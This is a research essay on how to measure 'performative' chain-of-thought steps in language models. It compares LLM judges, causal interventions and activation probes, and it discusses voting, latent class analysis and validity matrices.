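Suppose one model can give the answer to 17 × 24, which is 408, before it writes anything, and another has to write down every calculation, including 340 + 68. Both write the same six-step trace. For the causal test, we force each model to answer before and after each step, and count the step as having an effect if the probability of 408 changes by more than 0.1.

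| Step | Judge, either model | Causal test, 408 known | Causal test, 408 computed | Probe, 408 known | Probe, 408 computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | Performative | No effect | No effect | Settled | **Not settled** |
| 2. 17 × 20 = 340 | Contributes | No effect | No effect | Settled | **Not settled** |
| 3. 17 × 4 = 68 | Contributes | No effect | No effect | Settled | **Not settled** |
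| 4. 340 + 68 = 408 | Contributes | No effect | **Effect** | Settled | **Not settled** |
| 5. Checks by another route | Contributes | No effect | No effect | Settled | Settled |
| 6. States the answer | Performative | No effect | No effect | Settled | Settled |

The five labels in bold differ between the two models, although the text is the same. The judge's labels can't differ, because the judge sees only the text. It flags steps 1 and 6 for both models. The probe marks all six steps of one model as written after it had settled on its answer, but only steps 5 and 6 of the other. For the other model, the judge and the probe therefore mark the same number of steps but agree only on step 6.

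The labels also depend on which causal test we use. Forced answering shows no effect for steps 2 and 3, even in the model that needs them, but corrupting step 3 probably would show one. Resampling could give all six steps an advantage near zero for both models, so it can't distinguish a model that knows the answer from one that reliably works it out.

In an example from Li and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model had to find which of five students had the highest average speed. The logit lens gave the correct answer a probability of 0.97 from step 1, and the model then calculated the speeds correctly over ten more steps. A model that needed those calculations could have written the same text, so a judge would have no reason to label the two cases differently.

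Difficulty affects causal labels similarly. Du and colleagues found at least one consequential step in almost every solution to the hardest competition problems, but in a smaller share of solutions to easier ones. A calculation may look equally useful in both, but on an easy problem the model would have reached the answer without it.

### What each method responds to

A judge has only the text to go on, such as whether a step adds something new and whether it sounds like thinking, and these criteria can conflict. In one trace from Boppana and colleagues, the model answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was over 90% from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. A judge using the information rubric would accept the first pass and flag any later pass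 that added no new argument, while a judge using a looser rubric might accept all three because each reads like someone weighing the options.

Boppana and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume a speaker says only as much as is needed. Training rewards a model for correct answers, which encourages it to stay relevant but not to be brief. A judge that treats every sentence as purposeful will therefore rate too much of the trace as useful.

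Deliberative language is an especially poor guide if it is common after the answer has formed. Scalena and colleagues found that many sentences after the commitment boundary, where forced answers barely changed, opened with hedging words. We don't yet know how much judges rely on such words. Researchers could test this by deleting phrases like "Wait" and "let me check" from steps, leaving the calculations unchanged, and seeing whether the judges' labels change.

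A causal test compares the step with whatever the model would otherwise have had to work with. If other text leads to the same answer, the step will seem unimportant. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers before or after the commitment boundary in a model's solutions to competition problems, then forced an answer:

| Share of numbers altered | Original answer survives, numbers before the boundary altered | Original answer survives, numbers after it altered |
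|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They take this as evidence that the later text has little effect. But when they altered the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, which left the model no intact text to use, whereas the whole first part was still there when they altered the later numbers. The comparison therefore somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two parts.

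Even with the first part intact, altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, which suggests that text after commitment can still affect the answer. Some of those numbers may have been restatements of the answer, and the model could have copied the altered version. Leaving those restatements unaltered would show how much of the 28% comes from the model following the later calculations.

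A causal test with a threshold also checks whether a step had a large effect by itself. Du and colleagues sorted wrong solutions by how the model arrived at its answer. With thinking mode on, the probability of the wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of solutions, while in 24% a single step accounted for at least half of the rise. In a gradual rise, every step may fall below the threshold, so a researcher who tested the steps one by one could conclude that nothing in the trace mattered.

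"No effect" also refers only to the final answer. Scalena and colleagues point out that later text might still affect the model's confidence or how well it handles a follow-up question. This may not matter to someone who wants to shorten traces, but it is a reason not to call the text useless.

A probe's labels depend on whether it tracks the model's own answer or the correct one, and on the threshold. Li and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3, while Boppana and colleagues used 90% for their most confident traces. Scalena and colleagues read confidence from forced answers and set each trace's threshold halfway between the model's confidence without any reasoning and its confidence after all of it. If those two values are 0.2 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.55, so a reading of 0.6 would count as settled under this rule and the 0.3 rule but not under the 90% rule.

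Answers that span several tokens cause a further problem. Scalena and colleagues measure confidence by the probability of the answer's first token. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, 408, 418 and 425 all begin with the same token, so high confidence in "4" doesn't distinguish between them. Such collisions occurred at an average rate of about 9%, and the researchers discarded the affected traces. This avoids the error but leaves a sample in which the answers are easier to tell apart. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their lens may also underestimate the model's commitment to multi-token answers.

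### Can a step help as mere context?

A step that tells a reader nothing new might still help a model by putting useful words in front of it. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, studied how much of the benefit of reasoning comes from its words and how much from their order. They had a model write out its reasoning, rearranged the text, and gave it to a model (in some set-ups the same one) to answer from. The "probe" in their title is this second model, not an activation probe. In one of their eight set-ups, the results on multiple-choice exam questions were:

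| Text the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 49.9% |
| Question and reasoning, all words in random order | 69.6% |
| Question and reasoning, three-word blocks in random order | 78.3% |
| Question and reasoning, sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| Question and original reasoning | 84.2% |

Shuffling the sentences made almost no difference. Even fully scrambling the words preserved 57% of the benefit ((69.6 − 49.9) / (84.2 − 49.9) = 0.57), and 41% on hard mathematics problems in the same set-up.

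Wang and Wei removed sentences that declared an answer, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, so the model probably wasn't just finding the answer in the scrambled text. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so being on topic isn't enough. Wang and Wei conclude that most of the benefit comes from the words in the reasoning and from short phrases.

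This seems right for a model that reads finished reasoning, but their controls leave some doubt about mathematics. If we removed "The answer is 408" from the multiplication trace, 408 would still appear in steps 4 and 5. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) has the same difficulty. DeepSeek-V3.1 still answered 89.67% of a set of competition problems correctly with every word of the reasoning scrambled. The answers to those problems are whole numbers, so a model might do well by choosing a number that appears often.

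Wang and Wei also cut increasing amounts from the end of the reasoning. Accuracy fell smoothly, which they take as a sign that useful information is spread throughout the text. But average accuracy across traces would also fall smoothly if each trace had one decisive sentence and its position varied between traces. So their result is compatible with the sudden jumps in confidence that Scalena and colleagues found in individual traces.

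The shuffling experiments also don't test whether the order mattered when the model wrote the text. Someone given 340, 68 and 408 in any order can pick out the answer, but a model that needs to write out its intermediate results can't get 408 in step 4 until it has 340 and 68. So the order of steps could be essential for finding the answer even if it hardly matters for identifying the answer in the finished text.

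*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on arithmetic word problems paired with traces from other problems. These models wrote irrelevant traces but still answered 82% of problems correctly. They solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. Apparently, the models could solve short problems internally but needed relevant working for long ones.

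These studies make it plausible that repeating part of a question can help a model. But none of them isolates the effect of a single repeated sentence, so the explanation in the table is still conjecture. A direct test would replace only the restatements, in one run with paraphrases and in another with unrelated sentences of the same length.

### One name for several things

Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the assumption that two measures capture the same thing because they have the same name. This is an easy mistake to make with the word "performative". In the multiplication example where the model has to compute 408, a judge and a probe would both report that 33% of the trace is performative, but only one step would count as performative under both methods.

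The opposite mistake, the jangle fallacy, is to treat one thing as two because it has two names. Two of Li and colleagues' five types of mismatch, contradictory states and premature convergence, may be an example. Their signal strengths correlated at 0.94 across 12,004 traces, and Li and colleagues suggest that future work could merge the two.

But different labels don't prove that two methods measure different properties. They could be measuring the same property with a lot of error. Random error weakens correlations, and a standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without it:

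corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

As a hypothetical example, suppose judges' scores correlate at 0.30 with the results of a causal test. If two runs of the judge correlate at 0.6 and two runs of the causal test at 0.5, the correlation corrected for random error is 0.30 / √(0.6 × 0.5), or 0.55. A value close to 1 would suggest that both methods measure the same property. At 0.55, what they measure would still overlap, but random error alone wouldn't explain why they differ.

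The formula assumes that the two methods' errors are independent. That would be a poor assumption if one method is forced answering and the other is the probes that Scalena and colleagues trained on labels from forced answers. They acknowledge that the probes may have inherited the biases of forced answering, so some of the agreement between the two methods would be built in.

The evidence doesn't yet show whether judges and causal tests disagree because they use different criteria or because of measurement error. Du and colleagues' best untrained judge scored far below the noise ceiling, so noise in the causal labels can't explain most of the disagreement. But the judge may have been bad at estimating the property that the causal test measures.

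There is better evidence that timing and effect are different properties, because altering the text can change an answer the model had apparently settled on. Even two measures of timing can differ. Li and colleagues used the same kind of lens readings to calculate how often the model had committed to an answer by the middle of a trace, and how well the timing of its commitment matched the text. Either could plausibly serve as a measure of performative reasoning, but the correlation between them was 0.05 across 56 combinations of model and problem set. Each value is an average over many traces, so random errors are unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship. However, a correlation between averages is weak evidence about single steps.

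If the three methods measure the same property with some error, their disagreements should be scattered across all kinds of step and should shrink as researchers add rollouts and use better judges and probes. If they measure different properties, the disagreements should persist and be concentrated in particular kinds of step. For example, judges would keep accepting correct checks that causal tests show are unnecessary, but would rarely reject steps that those tests show are necessary.

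Researchers could also test the multiplication example by giving the same written solutions to a model that can answer without reasoning and to one that can't. If the methods measure different properties, the causal and probe labels should change between the models at the expected steps, while the judge's labels stay the same. The solutions would have to be ones that either model might have written, because Macar and colleagues found that sentences from outside a model's own reasoning had much less influence on what it finally did.

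## Can combining the three methods stop the judge's definition from shaping the result?

A causal test and a probe don't use the judge's rubric, so combining them with the judge might keep the rubric from determining the measured share of performative steps. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote, which counts a step as performative if at least two of the three methods flag it. A vote can weaken the rubric's influence, but how much depends on how often the other two methods disagree with each other and whether all three make mistakes on the same steps.

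### No study has published the joint table

To see what a vote would do in practice, we need all three labels for the same steps and a count of how often each of the eight combinations occurs. As of early October 2026, searches of the preprint server arXiv find no study that reports these counts, though one may exist elsewhere. Li and colleagues use all three kinds of method, but they had judges label whole traces, altered one chosen step per trace in their causal tests, and applied their lens to every step.

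Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) came closest to a three-way study in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They looked for the steps that five reasoning models could do without on mathematics problems. They first discarded steps with little measured influence on the answer, then tried removing the others one at a time. They kept a removal only if the model still gave the right answer in at least four of five attempts and still assigned the shortened text a fairly high probability. They then trained a probe to predict from activations which steps were removable, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict the same thing from the text. The probe was right at least 80% of the time and Gemini at most 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

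Combining the three methods doesn't provide three independent measurements, because the probe learned to reproduce the removal labels. In a vote, the probe and the removal labels would usually match and could outvote the judge. The researchers also cut each trace at the first point where the model had enough text to answer. This is reasonable for finding a minimal solution, but it excludes the later steps, which a probe for answer commitment would be most likely to flag.

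Nikankin and colleagues found that a probe predicted the labels about as well when it used the activations of a different model reading the same traces. That model had only the text to work from, so much of the information must be in the text. This counts against their conclusion that the text alone is probably not enough to identify important steps. Gemini may have done badly partly because it was given no labeled examples, whereas the probes were trained on them.

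Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, also use an intervention, a judge and probes, but each depends on the one before. They altered one step of a correct solution, removed everything after it and let Gemma 2 9B continue. If the final answer was wrong, they labelled the error as propagated. Otherwise, a judge decided whether the model had silently ignored the error or openly corrected it. They then trained the probes to predict these labels.

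Rewording the judge's prompt changed the share of silently ignored errors from 4.0% to 89.2% of 15,336 continuations. The number of propagated errors stayed the same because it was calculated without the judge, but that count was also unreliable. Two people checked 35 continuations labeled as propagating the error, all from a set of hard reasoning problems called BBH. They rejected 40% of the labels because the scoring program had marked right answers as wrong.

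### What a majority vote does

Suppose 40% of steps are truly performative. Each method has a sensitivity of 0.8, meaning that it flags 80% of the performative steps, and a specificity of 0.8, meaning that it correctly passes 80% of the others. Their errors are independent. Each method then reports a performative share of

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

The majority vote is right when at least two of the three methods are right, which has a probability of 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. It therefore labels 0.4 × 0.896 + 0.6 × 0.104, or about 42%, of the steps as performative.

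A looser rubric makes the judge flag more steps that contribute, which we can represent by lowering its specificity to 0.5. A stricter one makes it miss more performative steps, so its sensitivity falls to 0.5 instead. The other two methods stay the same:

| Rubric | Judge alone | Majority of three | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44% | 42% | 21% |
| Looser | 62% | 48% | 22% |
| Stricter | 32% | 38% | 13% |

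The looser rubric raises the share of steps the judge labels performative by 18 percentage points, and the share a majority of the three methods labels performative by about 6. Requiring all three methods to agree almost removes the effect of a looser rubric, but it misses about half of the performative steps and does little to reduce the effect of a stricter rubric.

The majority vote shifts about a third as much as the judge because the judge decides the result only when the other two methods disagree. In this example, they disagree on 32% of steps (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and 32% of 18 points is 5.8. If the causal test and the probe disagreed on most of the steps that a new rubric affected, the majority vote would shift much more.

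This can happen in the 17 × 24 trace. For the model that has to compute 408, the judge flags steps 1 and 6 under the information rubric, forced answering finds an effect only for step 4, and the probe reads a settled answer from step 5 onwards. At least two methods flag steps 1, 5 and 6, so a majority vote flags 50% of the steps. If a looser rubric treats single multiplications as routine, the judge also flags steps 2 and 3, and its share rises from 33% to 67%. The majority's share rises by the same amount, from 50% to 83%, because the other two methods disagree on both steps and the judge's vote decides.

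For the model that already knows 408, the causal test and the probe both flag all six steps, so a majority vote flags 100% of them whichever rubric the judge uses. The result still depends on the definitions of "performative" behind the causal test and the probe.

### Errors that the methods share

The example's most doubtful assumption is that the methods' errors are independent. If two methods made identical errors, they would decide every vote, and the majority's accuracy would fall from 0.896 to 0.80. If the probe always gave the same label as the judge, the looser rubric would raise the majority's share to 62%, the same as the judge's. If the probe instead made the same errors as the causal test, the rubric would have no effect on the majority's share, because the judge's label could never change the result.

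In practice, two methods are unlikely to share every error, but a probe trained on another method's labels can share nearly all of that method's errors. Jia and Mu first labeled continuations with a keyword rule, and their probes predicted these labels with 99.9% accuracy. When they switched to the judge's labels, the same kind of probe on the same activations reached only 75.0%. They attribute the difference to a flaw in the keyword rule, whose labels depended too much on the type of error they had inserted. The probe had learned this flaw from the labels. A researcher could create the same problem in reverse by rewriting a rubric until the judge's labels resemble the probe's.

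Methods with no such connection can still share errors if they all respond to a step's position. For example, three methods might use only a step's position, each flagging a random 80% of steps in the second half of every trace and a random 20% in the first half. Any two of them would agree on 68% of steps, as often as two methods in the voting example. Corrected for chance, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) would be 0.36. Within either half, they would still agree on 68% of steps, but kappa would be zero because chance alone produces that much agreement.

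Causal labels vary with a step's position. In Jia and Mu's experiment, an altered step led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time when it came early in the solution and 22.5% when it came late, partly because more steps can go wrong after an early error. Late steps may well be performative more often, in which case a method should flag more of them. But when a late step does matter, all three methods may still flag it as performative.

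Task difficulty could have a similar effect. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on simple word problems and in 40.9% on BBH. Probes also tend to find settled answers earlier on easy questions, so both methods may wrongly classify the few steps that matter on an easy problem as performative.

How researchers split traces into steps is another likely source of shared errors, because all three methods may mislabel a paragraph that mixes filler with necessary work. The best remedy is probably to repeat the whole comparison with the traces split differently.

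### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

A majority vote treats the three methods as equally reliable. Latent class analysis instead estimates how reliable each one is, even though no one knows the true labels. It assumes that every step belongs to one of two hidden classes, performative or not, and that the methods' errors are independent within each class. Under these assumptions,

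P(all three flag a step) = π s₁s₂s₃ + (1 − π)(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃)

where π is the true performative share, s₁ to s₃ are the sensitivities and c₁ to c₃ are the specificities. In the voting example this comes to 0.4 × 0.8³ + 0.6 × 0.2³, or 21%. The other seven combinations of labels have similar equations.

The eight proportions must add up to 1, so only seven can vary freely. There are also seven unknowns: the share, three sensitivities and three specificities. We can therefore solve for all of them if every method does better than chance.

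If the assumptions hold, combining the three methods completely removes the looser rubric's effect on the estimated performative share. With that rubric, the judge agrees with each of the other methods on 57% of steps instead of 68%, while the other two still agree with each other on 68%. The analysis attributes the change to the judge, estimates the judge's specificity at 0.5, and still estimates the performative share at 40%.

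But the estimates use all seven proportions, leaving none to test whether the errors are independent. If the judge and the probe make identical errors, the analysis estimates that both are perfect and that the causal test is worse than it is. The estimated share of performative steps is then 44% under the original rubric and 62% under the looser one. For the three methods that use no information about reasoning, the analysis estimates that 50% of steps are performative and that each method has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, but the hidden class is the second half of the trace. The model fits the data perfectly in both cases.

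Hui and Walter (1980), who studied diagnostic tests, showed that a second population with a different true share of positive cases can provide more information. Here, that population could be another set of problems with a different true share of performative steps. Two sets give 14 free proportions. If each method's error rates are the same on both sets, there are only eight unknowns, because the second set adds only its own performative share. The other six proportions can then help to test the model. If the error rates differ between the sets, there are 14 unknowns, which leaves no proportions for testing the model.

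Error rates seem unlikely to stay constant across very different tasks. The two people who checked the propagated-error labels rejected 40% of them on BBH but accepted all of those they checked on simple word problems and exam questions. One of Jia and Mu's probes, which predicted whether the model had silently ignored the error, beat a fixed guess by 21 percentage points on exam questions, tied with it on word problems and did 6 points worse on BBH. Constant rates would be more plausible across more similar sets of problems, but those sets would probably also have similar performative shares, and if the shares are equal, the second set adds no information.

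Another option is to measure the judge's error rates against human labels and correct its share:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the looser rubric, this gives (0.62 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.40, the right answer. But when the judge is weak, a small error in its estimated specificity can change the result substantially. If we had estimated specificity at 0.45 instead of 0.5, the result would have been 0.28.

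Overall accuracy isn't enough to check a judge against human labels. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), two judges decided whether a trace said that a hint had influenced the answer. They matched human labels 80% and 87% of the time. Together with the reported precision and false positive rates, these figures imply that each judge found only about a quarter to a third of the traces that people had marked as saying so. Human labels also suit the information rubric better than the conclusion rubric, because people can't see a step's effect in the text.

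### Does each method measure what its name says?

Latent class analysis assumes that the three methods measure one property with some error. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix is a way to test this. Researchers measure several properties, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations. For reasoning steps, correctness and redundancy are good additions because a judge could easily mistake either for performativity. The measurements might look like this:

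| Property | Judge | Causal test | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performativity | Rates how little the step contributes to the answer | Removes the step and measures how little the answer changes | Reads how settled the answer was before the step |
| Correctness | Rates whether the step follows from earlier ones | Corrects the step and measures how little the chance of a right answer rises | Predicts human ratings of the step's validity |
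| Redundancy | Rates how much of the step repeats earlier text | Compares the step's effect with and without the earlier text it repeats | Reads whether the step's result was present before the model wrote it |

The causal measure of correctness is the weakest of these, because a mistake that the model ignores would count as correct.

These nine measures have 36 pairwise correlations. Nine are between measures of the same property by different methods, nine are between different properties measured by the same method, and 18 are between different properties measured by different methods. If the methods measure performativity, their performativity scores should correlate clearly more with each other than with scores for the other two properties.

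If the judge's performativity scores correlate at 0.75 with its own redundancy scores but at only 0.20 with the causal test's performativity scores, the judge has mostly measured redundancy. We should expect this under the information rubric, because the judge checks only whether a step repeats earlier text. The correlation matrix can therefore show that a new rubric has changed what the judge measures, whereas a vote among the methods shows only that the percentage of steps labelled performative has changed.

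Existing evidence of agreement needs this kind of check. In *PACR* (2025), an LLM judge compared pairs of steps and chose which was more critical to the solution. More often than chance, it chose whichever step had raised the model's confidence in the correct answer more. The judge may have identified which step had the greater effect, or it may have favored correct, substantial steps, which also tend to raise confidence.

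Researchers have used the matrix on language models before. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether a model's extraversion score on one personality questionnaire correlated more with its extraversion score on a second questionnaire than with its scores on other traits. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a matrix for evaluating models in general, whose methods include rewording and translating the prompt. A judge, an intervention and a probe differ more from each other than two questionnaires or two versions of a prompt do, so using them would be a harder test.

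The matrix should use scores rather than yes-or-no labels where possible. If one method flags 20% of steps and another flags 60%, their labels can't correlate above 0.41, even if the second method flags every step the first does. A looser rubric could therefore lower a correlation just by changing how many steps the judge flags.

### A study that could test all of this

Du and colleagues have published their rollouts, the part of a three-way study that takes the most compute, and the models that wrote the solutions are open-weight. Another team could run the same text through those models to get probe readings and have judges label the same steps. The results would cover only mathematics and fairly small models, but they would be enough for a first table comparing the three methods on the same steps.

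The team should set the rubrics, the probe's threshold and the smallest causal effect that counts before looking at any results. It would need at least three rubrics, one asking whether a step repeats earlier text, one asking whether it affects the answer, and one asking whether the model seems to have already settled on an answer. If every judge applies every rubric to every step, the team can separate the effect of the definition from that of the judge model.

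The judges should not see the probe readings, the rollouts, the correct answer or the name of the model that wrote the trace. Whoever sets up the probe should not see the judges' labels. Planted errors like those Mittal and Arike used can help measure how often a judge is wrong about correctness, and planted repetitions could do the same for redundancy.

A random sample would contain too few steps with a large effect, since these made up less than 2% of Du and colleagues' main test set. The team should include extra steps of this kind and weight the results so that they reflect whole traces. If one combination of labels makes up 5% of steps, estimating its share to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 independent steps. Steps from the same trace resemble one another, so the team would need more than that.

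Each method also needs a noise ceiling, which the team could estimate by comparing two halves of the rollouts, two runs of each judge, and two probes trained on different traces.

The team could control for position by comparing the methods only on steps from the same part of a trace, and by adding a simple rule that flags late steps regardless of their content. Bogdan and colleagues plot the average importance of each type of sentence against its average position, which shows where position might mislead but doesn't remove its effect. Nikankin and colleagues tried to predict their probe's output from position, length and other surface features, and the combined features did much worse than the probe at identifying removable steps. The same test would be useful for the judges' labels and the causal labels. Difficulty needs a similar control, such as separate tables for easy and hard problems.

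### One combined label or separate shares?

A single combined label makes it easier to decide which steps to delete or penalize. If the methods measure the same property and make independent errors, the label is also more accurate than any one of them. But the gain may be small if the judge is weak. Suppose the judge is right 60% of the time, which was Gemini's best accuracy at predicting removable steps, and the other two methods are each right 80% of the time. A majority vote would then be right 83% of the time.

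If the methods measure different properties, the majority label is hard to interpret. In the multiplication trace for the model that computes 408, the share of performative steps is 33% under both the judge and the probe, and 83% under forced answering. Under the majority label it is 50%, which is the share of steps that meet at least two of the three definitions. This is not a better estimate of any of the three shares, and it is hard to think of a decision that depends on it.

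Averaging scores can also hide a contradiction. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared several measures of how faithful a model's reasoning is, using two models whose expected order came from a separate test. All the measures found a significant difference between the models, but one, based on blocking attention, ranked them in the wrong order. An average would have shown a smaller difference without revealing that one measure had reversed the order.

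Young recommends applying at least two classifiers and reporting the range of their results. This is better than reporting a single number, but the range is not a confidence interval. In the voting example with the looser rubric, the methods give 44%, 44% and 62%, a range that excludes the true share of 40%. Young compared only classifiers that read text, and notes that causal tests and probes might widen the range.

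It is safer to report the share of steps labeled performative separately for each method and each rubric, along with the joint table. Readers can then calculate a majority vote or any other combination and see how much it depends on the rubric. Voting is easier to justify among methods that use the same definition, such as several judge models with one rubric, because more of their disagreement is likely to be error.
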